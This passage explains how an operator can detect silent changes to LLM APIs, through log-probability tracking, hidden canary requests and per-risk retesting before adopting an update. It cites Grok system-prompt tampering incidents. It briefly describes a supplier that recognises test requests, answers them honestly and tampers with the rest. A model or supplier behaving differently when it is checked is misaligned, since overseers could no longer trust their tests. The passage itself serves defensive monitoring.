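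*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect such changes. A program sends a model the letter "x", asks for one fragment of text in reply and records the probabilities the model gave to the most likely fragments. A lasting shift in those probabilities suggests that the supplier has changed the model or the equipment that runs it. Checking every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The researchers monitored 189 services for more than four months and found nine likely changes among the 14 services they tracked at one company, Fireworks.

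Some changes are the kind of tampering the module is meant to stop. Chauvin and colleagues cite three incidents in 2025 in which the version of Grok on X ran with an altered system prompt. xAI, Grok's developer, blamed two of them on rogue employees.

Only 23% of the services available through OpenRouter, the intermediary in Keramat and colleagues' prototype, returned the necessary probabilities. For the rest, the operator can use a method that needs only a model's answers, such as the one in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026). Alternatively, the operator can regularly send each model 30 requests it has always got right. If an update makes the model fail on 10% of such requests, the chance of at least one failure among the 30 is 96%. These requests should look like ordinary ones and change from time to time, because a malicious supplier that recognised them could answer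 them honestly and tamper with its answers to other requests.

When a check finds a change, the operator should repeat the full test before relying on the new version. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) recommends testing separately for each kind of risk and blocking any update that fails one of the tests. In early trials, such tests found problems that overall scores had missed. The factory should therefore set a separate pass mark for requests that involve cutting or painting, since a new model could get better at moving boxes and worse at deciding when to paint. If the module uses reputation, the new version should also start with a fresh score, because the old score reflects the previous version's performance.
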